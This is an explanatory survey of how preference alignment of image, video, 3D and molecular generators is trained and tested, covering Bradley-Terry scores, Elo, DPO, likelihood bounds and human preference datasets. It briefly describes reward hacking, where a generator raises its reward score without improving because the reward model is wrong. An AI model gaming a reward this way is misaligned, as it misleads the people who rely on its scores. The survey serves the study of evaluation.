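# Evaluating preference alignment in image, video, 3D and molecular generators

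## What preference alignment is and what a test of it measures

Preference alignment is a second round of training for a generative model. In the first round, the model learns to produce outputs that resemble its training data, such as pictures from the web or molecules from a database. In the second, developers adjust the model to produce more of what people like or ask for, or more outputs with some desired property. The practice spread to generators of images, video, 3D objects and molecules from language models, where it helped turn text predictors into chatbots.

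The second round is needed because a model's output can resemble the training data without being useful. An image model can produce a convincing street scene with the wrong number of cars. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to a training objective that rewards likelihood rather than faithfulness to the prompt. Similarly, in drug design, *Aligning Target-Aware Molecule Diffusion Models with Exact Energy Optimization* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier generators gave every training molecule equal weight, although drug developers want only the ones that bind strongly and that a laboratory can make.

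A generator takes a condition and returns an output. For images, video and 3D objects the condition is usually a text prompt; in drug design it is a protein, and the output is a small molecule meant to bind to it. Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models, which work by removing noise. In one common version, training blends a real sample $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

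At $t=0$ the sample is clean, at $t=1$ it is pure noise, and at $t=0.5$ it is an even mixture. A neural network learns to predict the direction from the clean sample to the noise, given the mixture. To make something new, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps. The image generator in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes 40 steps during its preference training. For molecules, the noise shifts the positions of the atoms and scrambles their chemical types, and the network restores both.

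### From choices to scores

Preference data mostly come as pairs: two outputs for the same prompt, and a label for the better one. To get from such choices to a numerical scale, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each output has a score $r$, and the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

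Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1+0.368)$, or 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Because the model uses only the difference between two scores, the scores have no natural zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A picture of a cat that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a picture of a bridge, made from a different prompt, that scores 3. The model also ranks all outputs on a single scale, so it cannot represent a public that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles do occur in pooled votes from different groups, as Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) note in the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*.

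Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same formula in other units:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

One unit of Bradley-Terry score is about 174 Elo points. A model with a 100-point Elo lead should win 64% of the votes, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a voting platform for language models. With a 400-point lead, its odds of winning a vote are ten to one.

Public arenas, websites where visitors choose between two anonymous outputs, report their results in Elo. Xu and colleagues' image generator rose from 1115 to 1193 in a text-to-image arena after preference training. Under the Elo formula, that 78-point gain gives the new version an expected score of 61% against the old one, so the old version would still take roughly four votes in ten. A rating of 1193 has no meaning by itself, and ratings from different arenas are not comparable, because each arena chooses its own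 reference point. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts that AI models built, sets the average at 1000, while *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of 1.8 million votes on chatbots, sets one old version of GPT-4 at 1000.

Classic Elo updates the ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the final ratings. For that reason, *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people vote on answers to scientific questions, fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, as Chatbot Arena does.

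### Two ways to train on preferences

The older route goes through a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Training shows it preference pairs and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve above. If the network puts the preferred image ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31; if it puts it behind by 1, the penalty is 1.31. Some teams collect grades in place of pairs. Xu and colleagues tried both on images from the same pool of generators, once with side-by-side choices and once with grades from 1 to 5, and settled on grades because the generator they then trained made finer textures and fewer artifacts. The evidence they print for this is a handful of sample images, so it is more a report of experience than a measurement.

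With a reward model in hand, the cheapest way to use it is best-of-N selection: generate N images and keep the one with the highest score. The generator itself stays as it was. To change it, developers use reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward while charging a fee for drifting away from the original generator:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

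Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is the output, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original generator, and the KL term measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old. The exact solution multiplies each output's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, so one extra point of reward makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta=0.1$. With a small $\beta$, the quality of the outputs therefore depends almost entirely on the reward model being right. Where it is wrong, the score rises without the output getting better, which is called reward hacking.

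Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. The trick is to run the exact solution backwards. If the best generator for a given reward is known, then so is the reward for which a given generator is best:

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \text{a term that depends only on } c$$

The last term cancels when comparing outputs for the same prompt. The remaining terms go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the generator to raise the probability of preferred outputs, relative to the original, by more than that of rejected ones. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the generator currently has in the wrong order.

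DPO has to be adapted for diffusion models, because nobody can compute the exact probability that such a model assigns to a finished image. The usual adaptation, Diffusion-DPO, uses denoising errors instead. It adds noise to both images in a pair and trains the model so that its denoising error, compared with the original model's, falls more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Gu and colleagues do the same with molecules, using one error term for atom positions and another for atom types.

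### Testing the generator and testing the evaluator

Both the generator and the evaluator, which is a reward model or an AI judge, need testing. A test of the generator measures whether people prefer its outputs after training to its outputs before training, or to a competitor's. A test of the evaluator measures whether its choices match people's. A paper may report either result as a success of "alignment", but one can be good while the other is bad.

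An evaluator can score well on a preference test and still make a generator worse when used to train it. Suppose a test set holds 100 pairs of dog pictures, each with a prompt that gives the number of dogs. In 80 pairs, one picture is sharp and the other blurred, and people choose the sharp one. In the other 20, both are sharp, and people choose the one with the right number of dogs. An evaluator that responds only to sharpness gets the 80 right and half of the 20 by chance, for an accuracy of 90%. A developer then uses it to train a generator whose pictures are already all sharp and show the right number of dogs 60% of the time. The reward doesn't depend on the count, so training can make the count less accurate. Suppose it is now right only 30% of the time. If people judge by the count, the new version wins 12 of 100 comparisons with the old one on average, loses 42 and ties 46. Counting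 each tie as half a win, its win rate is 35%.

Conversely, an evaluator that misjudges many individual pairs can still rank generators correctly. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B on 70% of prompts, and an evaluator matches them on only 60% of pairs, with mistakes spread evenly. It will choose A on $0.7\times0.6 + 0.3\times0.4 = 54\%$ of prompts, which is enough to rank A first over a few thousand prompts. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of a fixed blind spot like the one for dogs.

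Both patterns occur in practice. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where people typed prompts and chose between two images, then trained a reward model, PickScore, on the choices. Its accuracy on single pairs was only 70.5%. But when they computed Elo ratings for 45 generator settings from users' choices and again from PickScore's, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.790. When PickScore selected one image out of 100, raters preferred it to a plain single output 71.4% of the time.

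*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two evaluators with the same accuracy can lead an image generator to produce different results. HPSv3, a reward model fitted to more than a million preference pairs, matched people's choices on 66.8% of pairs in a standard test set, and the paper's own reward model matched them on 66.3%. But HPSv3 could tell a correct caption from an incorrect one in only 76.5% of cases, compared with 89.4% for the vision-language model it was built from. When Su and colleagues trained image generators against each of several reward models, those trained against their own model scored highest throughout on GenEval, an automatic check of objects, colours, counts and positions. For a prompt that specified a flat vector logo on a white background, the generator trained against HPSv3 returned a photorealistic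 portrait on black. GenEval measures whether images are correct, not whether people like them, so the result does not prove that people would prefer the images produced with the new reward model.

A third situation confuses the two tests. If developers train a generator against a reward model and then report that model's scores as evidence of progress, the training itself almost guarantees that the scores will rise. Liu and colleagues call this circular. DPO has a subtler version of the problem because the generator is also an implicit reward model. Researchers can check how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly, but this tests it as an evaluator, and people still have to judge the images it generates.

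### Wins, ties and agreement

The basic measure for a generator is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which people choose its output. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. Out of 100 comparisons with 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses, it is 45% if ties count as nothing, 60% if they count as half a win, and 64% if they are excluded. Arenas mostly count a tie as half a win. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* treats "both are bad" votes the same way, so a tie between two bad outputs affects the ratings just as a tie between two good ones does.

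Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which an evaluator picks the output that people picked. Kirstain and colleagues allow for ties by giving the evaluator a full point for matching the user's answer, half a point when only one of them calls a tie, and nothing otherwise. Under this rule, an evaluator that always answers "tie" scores above 50%. The random baseline in their test was 56.8%, so the 70.5% scored by their evaluator, PickScore, was only 13.7 points better than chance. Human experts scored 68.0%, but they had not written the prompts and had to guess what the users had in mind.

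No evaluator can reach 100%, because people disagree. If the true score difference in a pair is 1, 27% of voters will choose the lower-scoring output, and even an evaluator that knows the true scores will get those votes wrong. Su and colleagues cite agreement between annotators as low as 73%. If two independent raters agree on 73% of pairs, an evaluator that does not know who is voting can match at most about 84% of individual votes. An accuracy in the high sixties is still far below that ceiling, but the gap is about half what it would be if 100% were possible.

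To compare whole leaderboards, researchers use rank correlation, most often Spearman's. For $n$ generators, with $d$ the difference between a generator's places in the two rankings,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With four generators, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8, so a correlation over a short list is somewhat unreliable. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to rank image-editing models and compared the order with that of LMArena, a public voting site. The correlation was 0.86 when the judge compared outputs in pairs and 0.36 when it graded each output separately.

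Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance, since two people who answer by tossing coins will agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Li and colleagues ran one AI judge five times on the same material and treated the runs as five raters. On one set of human-labelled pairs, alpha was 0.73 when the judge graded items separately and 0.86 when it compared them in pairs. These figures measure how consistent the judge is, not how accurate, because a judge that made the same mistakes in all five runs could still score 1.

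### What "preference" means for molecules

Work on molecules uses the same vocabulary, but the preferences usually don't come from people. Gu and colleagues take two candidate molecules for each protein, compute a property such as binding energy with chemistry software, and label the better one the winner. *Multi-domain Distribution Learning for De Novo Drug Design* (2025) first has its generator produce the molecules, then forms pairs in which the winner has the more desirable properties. Once the pairs are labelled, the mathematics is the same as in DPO, including the Bradley-Terry formula.

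An image reward model estimates preferences that only people can supply, whereas the reward for molecules is a known function. Gu and colleagues note that they use ready-made pairs only because computing the reward for every new molecule would take too much computation. Disagreement between raters therefore doesn't limit the accuracy a model can reach, and the ranking of every pair could be checked exactly. It is less certain whether the computed property, often a docking score that estimates how strongly the molecule binds, matches what the molecule would do in a test tube.

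In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis compared molecules in pairs, producing more than 5,000 annotations, and a simple neural network learned to score molecules from their choices. The score captured aspects of the chemists' judgement that the standard computed measures did not capture.

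## Why tests built for text do not carry over directly

Developers of image, video, 3D and molecular generators borrowed tests of preference alignment from chatbot developers. Each test relies on an assumption that is easy to overlook because text nearly always satisfies it.

### Five ways to test a text model

Text models are easiest to test on questions whose answers a program can check. It can compare the last line of a maths solution with the right number, run generated code, or search a reply for a forbidden letter. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for text reward models, includes instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A program can also check some images. Given the prompt "a photo of a yellow bowl and a white baseball glove", used in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues,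 2026), an object detector can look for both objects and check their colours. But unlike a search for the letter u, an object detector makes mistakes, and it cannot determine whether a picture of a harbour at dusk is gloomy enough. In chemistry, software can check whether a molecule obeys the rules of bonding, but passing that check does not show that the molecule works as a drug.

Developers often use a second language model to grade or compare open-ended replies. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, mention that such AI judges are known to have position bias and to favour their own output. The method also assumes that the judge receives everything a reader would. This is true for text, because both get the same characters, but a judge of video often gets only a sample of the frames and so misses a flicker that occurs between two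 of them. Liu and colleagues add that an AI judge can be no better than the multimodal model behind it.

Public voting replaces the judge with visitors to a website. It assumes that people can tell which output is better by looking, and that all voters see the same thing. Both assumptions mostly hold for a chatbot's reply, although few voters check its facts, and they hold nearly as well for a still image. What voters see of a video or a 3D object depends much more on how the site displays it, and a casual visitor has no basis for judging a molecule.

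Reward-model benchmarks test the evaluator rather than the generator. The first for text, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes its coding part as pairing a correct program with a buggy one. RewardBench's successor, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts and usually offers one right reply and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The team establishes the right reply differently depending on the subject. Programs check whether replies follow precise instructions. For maths, the team takes the answer that most attempts agree on and then verifies every item by hand. For factual questions, two language models label each reply independently, and the team keeps a label only if they agree. For a set on staying on topic, the team creates wrong replies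 by having a model answer a slightly altered version of the prompt.

These tests require an output that is certain to be worse. For images, a tester can alter the prompt to request four dogs, then use the result as the worse response to a prompt for three. This works only if the generator drew four dogs, and the test is needed because generators miscount. No similar method exists for beauty or style, so benchmarks have to rely on people's choices.

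Even for text, a reward model with a high benchmark score may not train a chatbot well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the best reward models of 2024, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results when developers used the models to train chatbots. RewardBench 2 scores correlate well with the results of best-of-N selection, but Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model can still train a chatbot badly if the two come from different model families.

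Likelihood-based measures need no new outputs, raters or judges. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives each a probability, so the probability of a whole reply $x$ to a prompt $c$ is a product of known numbers. In logarithms it is a sum:

$$\log p(x\mid c)=\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish two measures built on this number. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply the higher probability. Reward accuracy, used with DPO, is the share in which training shifted the odds towards the preferred reply, whatever the odds were before.

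Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can disagree. Suppose the original model makes the rejected reply 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, and 75% of raters choose the preferred one. Perfect DPO training with $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one by $0.75/0.25=3$, which leaves the rejected reply about 333 times as likely. The pair counts as right for reward accuracy because training raised those odds, but wrong for ranking accuracy because the rejected reply is still more likely.

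The preference-trained chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested gave the preferred response a higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of pairs on most common datasets, partly because DPO rarely corrects pairs that the original model ranks wrongly. This ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but moved in opposite directions once the model was far from its starting point. Likelihood was therefore a doubtful guide to people's preferences even for models where it is easy to compute.

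### What a diffusion model offers in place of a likelihood

A diffusion model can reach the same picture along countless denoising paths, and the picture's probability adds up all of them. Training provides only a lower bound on its logarithm, called the ELBO (evidence lower bound). Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, write the bound, here $B$, as the true value minus a gap $D$:

$$B_\theta(x)=\log p_\theta(x\mid c)-D_\theta(x),\qquad D_\theta(x)\ge 0$$

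The bound is practical because it is essentially the average denoising error with its sign reversed. In the form that Choi and colleagues use, with the constant written out,

$$B_\theta(x_0)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2\Big]+C(x_0)$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the direction from the clean sample to the noise, and $w(t)$ is the weight on each noise level. The term $C(x_0)$ depends on the image but not on the network. It cancels when we compare two models' scores for the same image, as in DPO, but not when we compare one model's scores for two images, so denoising error alone is not enough to measure ranking accuracy.

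DPO compares how far training has moved the preferred output $x^+$ and the rejected output $x^-$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *LLaDA 1.5* (2025), put a bound in place of each log-probability, which gives a score made of four bounds:

$$\hat m=\beta\big[B_\theta(x^+)-B_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)\big]-\beta\big[B_\theta(x^-)-B_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)\big]$$

Putting the gaps back in gives the true margin:

$$m=\hat m+\beta\big[D_\theta(x^+)-D_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)\big]-\beta\big[D_\theta(x^-)-D_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)\big]$$

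Two of the bounds enter with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, so $\hat m$ is neither a lower nor an upper bound on $m$ and can have the wrong sign. Suppose training raises the bound for the preferred image by 1, the gap between that bound and the true log-probability shrinks by 2, and nothing changes for the rejected image. The true log-probability of the preferred image then falls by 1. With $\beta=1$, the measured margin is $+1$ and the true margin is $-1$, so reward accuracy counts the pair as a success even though training made the preferred image less likely.

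How much this matters depends on the size of the gaps between the bounds and the actual probabilities. Zhu and colleagues consider them negligible in a well-trained model. Jiang and colleagues agree, but argue that reinforcement learning then widens them, because training can lower the bound of a bad output without lowering its probability. Their experiments were on text diffusion models and robot control, so the size of the effect in image generators is an open question. Still, alignment tests examine a model after preference training, when the bound is least reliable.

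The estimated bounds also contain random error, because each is an average over random noise and computing time limits the number of samples. If the true margin is 1 and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, about one estimate in six has the wrong sign. The error also raises the average training loss, because the loss is a convex function of the margin. If the true margin is 0 but the estimates are $+2$ and $-2$ equally often, the average loss is 1.13 instead of 0.69. Zhu and colleagues reduce the error by taking eight samples per bound, each at its own noise level, and by giving both models the same samples so that part of the error cancels. Liu and colleagues describe two further approximations in Diffusion-DPO. It minimises an upper bound on the intended loss, and it substitutes randomly noised images for the model's own denoising path.

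*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) showed that a deterministic version of the sampler lets researchers compute the log-likelihood itself to any accuracy. However, an accurate value takes hundreds to thousands of steps for one image, according to *Variational Bayesian Imaging with an Efficient Surrogate Score-based Prior* (2023). The value also applies only to the deterministic sampler. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains that the random sampler built on the same network is a different probabilistic model.

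Computing the likelihood itself would not reliably test whether an output matches its prompt. *What happens to diffusion model likelihood when your model is conditional?* (Cross and Ragni, 2024) computed it for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and found that it could not reliably match images to captions. In a speech generator, likelihood rose steeply in the last stages of denoising as the audio became cleaner, but the audio also became less intelligible, with the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong rising from 8% to 19%. However, Cross and Ragni note that earlier work had matched images to labels fairly well using the bound, which takes less computation, so it is not quite clear what these likelihoods measure.

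The difficulty comes from diffusion rather than from images. Zhu and colleagues' model, which generates text by filling in hidden words, has the same problem. So does *LLaDA2.0* (2025), a text diffusion model scaled up to 100 billion parameters, whose developers ran DPO on 1.5 million preference pairs using bounds in place of likelihoods. Conversely, some video generators produce tokens one after another, and Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video Generation Models* that ordinary DPO works on these without adaptation. Image generators that fill in hidden tokens are a less clear case. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) treats their likelihood as directly available, but its formula averages over the hidden tokens, so the result depends on which tokens are hidden.

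Developers can still train on the bound. Choi and colleagues compared several likelihood estimators, losses and samplers on one image generator, and found that the choice of estimator mattered most. With the ELBO, they raised the generator's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours, 4.6 times as efficiently as an earlier method that estimates likelihood from the whole denoising path. The bound was good enough to guide training, but the evidence that training had worked came from GenEval, which checks finished images.

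### Local faults, display and cost

Text is already divided into words, sentences and steps, and Pan and colleagues describe reward models that grade each step, so a wrong step in a proof can be marked separately. A preference label on an image, however, applies to the whole image. *ToPO* (2026), a paper on preference training for image generators, notes that each pair enters the loss as a single comparison of image-level scores. If an image loses because of a deformed hand, its well-drawn sky is penalized too. Win rates are limited in the same way, because they show that people liked one generator less but not what was wrong with its images. Some datasets record more detail, such as RichHF-18K, for which Liu and colleagues report that 27 trained annotators marked the faulty regions of each image and the words of the prompt that it had missed.

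Tests for video also have to account for time. Li and colleagues explain in their survey that small errors in single frames accumulate, so a character's face or clothes can drift in a long video even if a short clip looks fine. Averaging scores over frames can hide faults. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a visible fault, the average score is 99%, but only about 30% of five-second clips at 24 frames per second have no faults. A test that only counts faults also favours nearly static scenes, which video generators already tend to produce because less movement leaves less to go wrong.

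Text reads much the same in any font, but the appearance of a 3D object depends on the camera angle, lighting and background chosen to show it. A single view can hide serious faults, such as a hole in the surface or a second face on the back of a head. Images and video depend less on how they are displayed, but a thumbnail hides small artefacts, and a slow connection can make smooth motion look jerky. A visual test therefore has to fix its display settings and publish them, or its results will reflect the display as well as the generator.

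People can compare two images faster than two long essays, so a single image rating need not be expensive. The total cost is still higher because programs can check so little that people must do more of the work. For video, watching two ten-second clips one after the other takes 20 seconds, so three raters for each of 10,000 pairs need 167 hours of viewing, plus time to decide on their answers. Li and colleagues call reliable supervision of temporal properties scarce and expensive, and say that developers therefore turn to substitute measures and trained evaluators, which may bring biases of their own.

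A drawing of a molecule shows which atoms are bonded to each other, and an experienced chemist can use it to spot an unstable or awkward structure. But nobody can tell from the drawing how strongly the molecule binds to a protein or whether it damages the liver, so adding more raters would not help. Evidence about these properties has to come from calculation and, ultimately, from laboratory tests.

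### What a test should measure in each modality

These differences lead to a separate list for each kind of output.

| Modality | Property | What to measure | Where the evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Prompt fidelity | Whether objects, counts, colours, positions and written words match the prompt | Detectors for simple prompts; people or AI judges for the rest |
| Images | Visual quality | Which picture people prefer for composition, light and detail | Human comparisons |
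| Images | Artefacts | How many faults there are, where, and how serious | People who mark regions |
| Images | Diversity | How much the outputs for one prompt differ | Many outputs per prompt |
| Video | Motion | Whether the requested action happens, and how much moves | Whole clips at normal speed |
| Video | Consistency over time | Whether people, objects and backgrounds keep their appearance | Neighbouring frames and distant ones |
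| Video | Physical plausibility | Whether things fall, collide and persist as real ones do | People or AI judges, with prompts that involve physical events |
| 3D objects | Agreement between views | Whether every side belongs to the same object | Pictures from fixed cameras all round |
| 3D objects | Geometry | Holes, loose parts and surfaces that cut through each other | Software that inspects the shape itself |
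| 3D objects | Usability | Whether an artist can edit, animate or print the object | A trial in the intended program |
| Molecules | Validity | Whether the bonds and the arrangement in space are chemically possible | Chemical rules in software |
| Molecules | Binding | How strongly the molecule binds to its target, and whether it spares other proteins | Docking scores first, laboratory measurements later |
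| Molecules | Synthesis | Whether chemists can make it, and in how many steps | Software estimates and chemists' review |
| Molecules | Safety | Toxicity and other harmful effects | Predictive models, then laboratory tests |

The lists overlap. Video also needs everything in the image rows, and a 3D object must also match its prompt. Harmful content is a concern for images and video too, and Li and colleagues include avoiding it among the aims of video alignment.

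The properties need separate scores because improving one can worsen another. A frozen video is perfectly consistent but has no motion, and a molecule that binds tightly may be impossible to make. A single combined score either hides these trade-offs or reflects whatever weights its designer chose.

Diversity needs a different test set-up because it is a property of a set of outputs. A generator that returns the same excellent picture every time can win every pairwise comparison. Liu and colleagues describe loss of variety as a known side effect of training on rewards, so a test that shows raters one output per prompt will miss a likely problem.

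### What does carry over

Much of the text toolkit still applies, mainly the parts that concern how people choose rather than what they choose between. The Bradley-Terry model requires only a record of which output won, so it works for any type of output. Pairwise comparison also carries over, because people who disagree about whether a picture deserves a 6 or an 8 may still agree that it is better than another.

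Order swapping also transfers unchanged. For example, a judge comparing two equally good generators might decide 70% of pairs on the merits, half for each generator, and pick whichever output comes first in the other 30%. Generator A would then win 65% of comparisons if it always came first and 35% if it always came second. Showing each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties brings the result back to 50%. AI judges of images also have position bias, as Liu and colleagues report, so they need order swapping too. The method still works when clips play one after the other, where position means order in time.

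The method of judging outputs against written criteria carries over from text, but the criteria themselves must change. Malik and colleagues use written criteria to label replies as safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues describe MHP, an image dataset for which 210 crowd workers chose between pictures on aesthetics, detail and agreement with the prompt, and then overall. Asking about each quality separately can show when a generator's pictures have become more attractive but follow the prompt less closely.

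The idea behind the "Ties" questions in RewardBench 2 may suit images even better than text. These questions have several equally good answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the distance between the two groups should exceed the spread among the right answers. Nearly every image prompt also has many equally good answers. If five correct pictures of a dog on a beach score between 3.0 and 3.4, and a picture of a cat scores 2.0, the distance is 1.0 and the spread is 0.4, so the reward model passes. If the correct pictures instead range from 3.0 for a terrier to 5.0 for a spaniel, the spread of 2.0 exceeds the distance of 1.0 and the model fails. A generator trained on it would probably favor spaniels.

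Pairwise comparison is worse than direct scoring when software computes a molecule's quality. Pairs help when people cannot score consistently, but a program gives the same number every time. Reducing its scores to wins and losses hides whether two molecules differ slightly or greatly in computed binding energy. This may be convenient for DPO training, but a test should report the scores themselves.

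## Human comparisons of images and video

Most automatic tests of image and video generators rely on choices people made earlier. Researchers have collected these choices from volunteers, who generate their own images on a website, and from paid raters, who judge images someone else has prepared. The two groups answer slightly different questions, because a volunteer picks the image closer to what they had in mind, while a paid rater has only the written prompt to go by and must guess what else the prompt's writer wanted.

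### Volunteers and paid raters

Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. After each choice, the site replaced the losing image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. In pilot tests, showing two images and allowing ties kept users more engaged and made raters agree more than showing four images or forbidding ties. To limit careless voting, the team required a Gmail or Discord login, capped each user's interactions (initially at 1,000), and banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the site at once. In all, 6,394 users made 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts.

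The team could not control what people voted on, and a few prompts took up much of the data. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), in which Wu, Hao and colleagues introduced the rival dataset HPD v2, reports that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic examples used a prompt that appeared more than 50 times, although such prompts made up only 4.7% of the distinct ones. Kirstain and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving examples with frequent prompts less weight when they trained PickScore, but anyone who trains on the raw pairs has to make the same correction. The winner-stays rule also makes the number of pairs overstate the number of independent judgements, because an image that wins five rounds appears in at least five pairs.

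For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors, 50 to rank images and seven to check the rankings. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and the team hired 61% of the applicants. An applicant whose top choices often differed from the checkers' could still get the job by explaining those differences well.

The dataset's 798,090 choices come from only 111,515 rankings. For the training data, one person ranked four images per prompt. Each ranking contains six pairs, so 107,515 rankings gave 645,090 choices. For the test data, ten people each ranked nine or ten images for each of 400 prompts, which gave the other 153,000. Choices from the same ranking cannot contradict each other, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Since only one person ranked each group of training images, the training data cannot show where people disagree.

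Many of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts typed by users of the image generator Stable Diffusion. About 15% of those include the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain the word "artstation", after a website for artists. A generator that never saw these words in training cannot respond to them, which makes the comparison unfair. Wu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as a "renaissance oil painting" and also as "hyper-realist". ChatGPT reduced this to a regal depiction of the goddess, which resolved the contradiction but lost the request for an oil painting. As a result, the raters judged images made from tidier and vaguer prompts than people actually type.

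For a third dataset, ImageRewardDB, the researchers gave annotators a written policy on which images to prefer. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators grade each image from 1 to 7 for prompt match, fidelity and overall quality, tick boxes for faults such as malformed bodies, and then rank the four to nine images made from each prompt. The instructions said that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the prompt. Under that rule, a picture of Spider-Man with two legs and the wrong background should normally rank above one with three legs and the right background. The labels therefore partly reflect the researchers' policy instead of the annotators' taste, though many people might choose the same way without the policy.

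The ImageReward team also rejected applicants whose answers on a trial task agreed too little with those of the researchers or other annotators. In a check on 778 pairs, two annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time even after this selection and training, and two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time.

### Separate grades and marked regions

A single choice between two images does not show why a rater preferred one. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two pictures of a boat on a river, where the more beautiful picture has two boats instead of one. For the paper's dataset, MHP, raters graded both images in a pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt, and overall quality. Three people graded each of the 918,315 pairs. The researchers dropped 12 of the 210 crowd workers who took a trial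 task because their answers differed too much from the majority's.

The team then reduced each rater's grades to a win, loss or tie, so a 5 against a 1 counts the same as a 4 against a 3. They averaged the three raters' results, so a pair gets a label of 0.67 if two raters prefer the first image and one prefers the second. In the boat example, comparing the overall label with the other three shows whether beauty or the match to the prompt mattered more to the raters.

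RichHF-18K also records where the faults are. To build it, Liang, He and colleagues (*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2023) had three people examine each of about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. These annotators marked faulty spots and any words in the prompt that were missing from the image, and gave each image four grades from 1 to 5. Each click marked a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height, or about 0.8% of the area of a square image, so a few clicks could cover a deformed hand.

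Liang and colleagues combined the three raters' answers by averaging the grades and the maps of marked spots, and by taking a majority vote on each word. A fault that only one rater noticed therefore still shows faintly on the map, while a missed word that only one rater noticed is dropped. All three raters gave the same grade in about 25% of cases, and their grades were within one point of each other in about 85%. Purely random grading would produce 4% and 23%. Chance agreement is somewhat higher than that because real grades cluster in the middle of the scale, but the raters clearly agreed a good deal.

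All five datasets reflect who and what the researchers let in:

| Dataset | Raters | Prompts | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Mostly college-educated annotators who agreed with the researchers | Typed by Stable Diffusion users | From DiffusionDB, made with Stable Diffusion |
| Pick-a-Pic | Social media users interested in making images | Their own, with many repeats | Only generators from the Stable Diffusion family |
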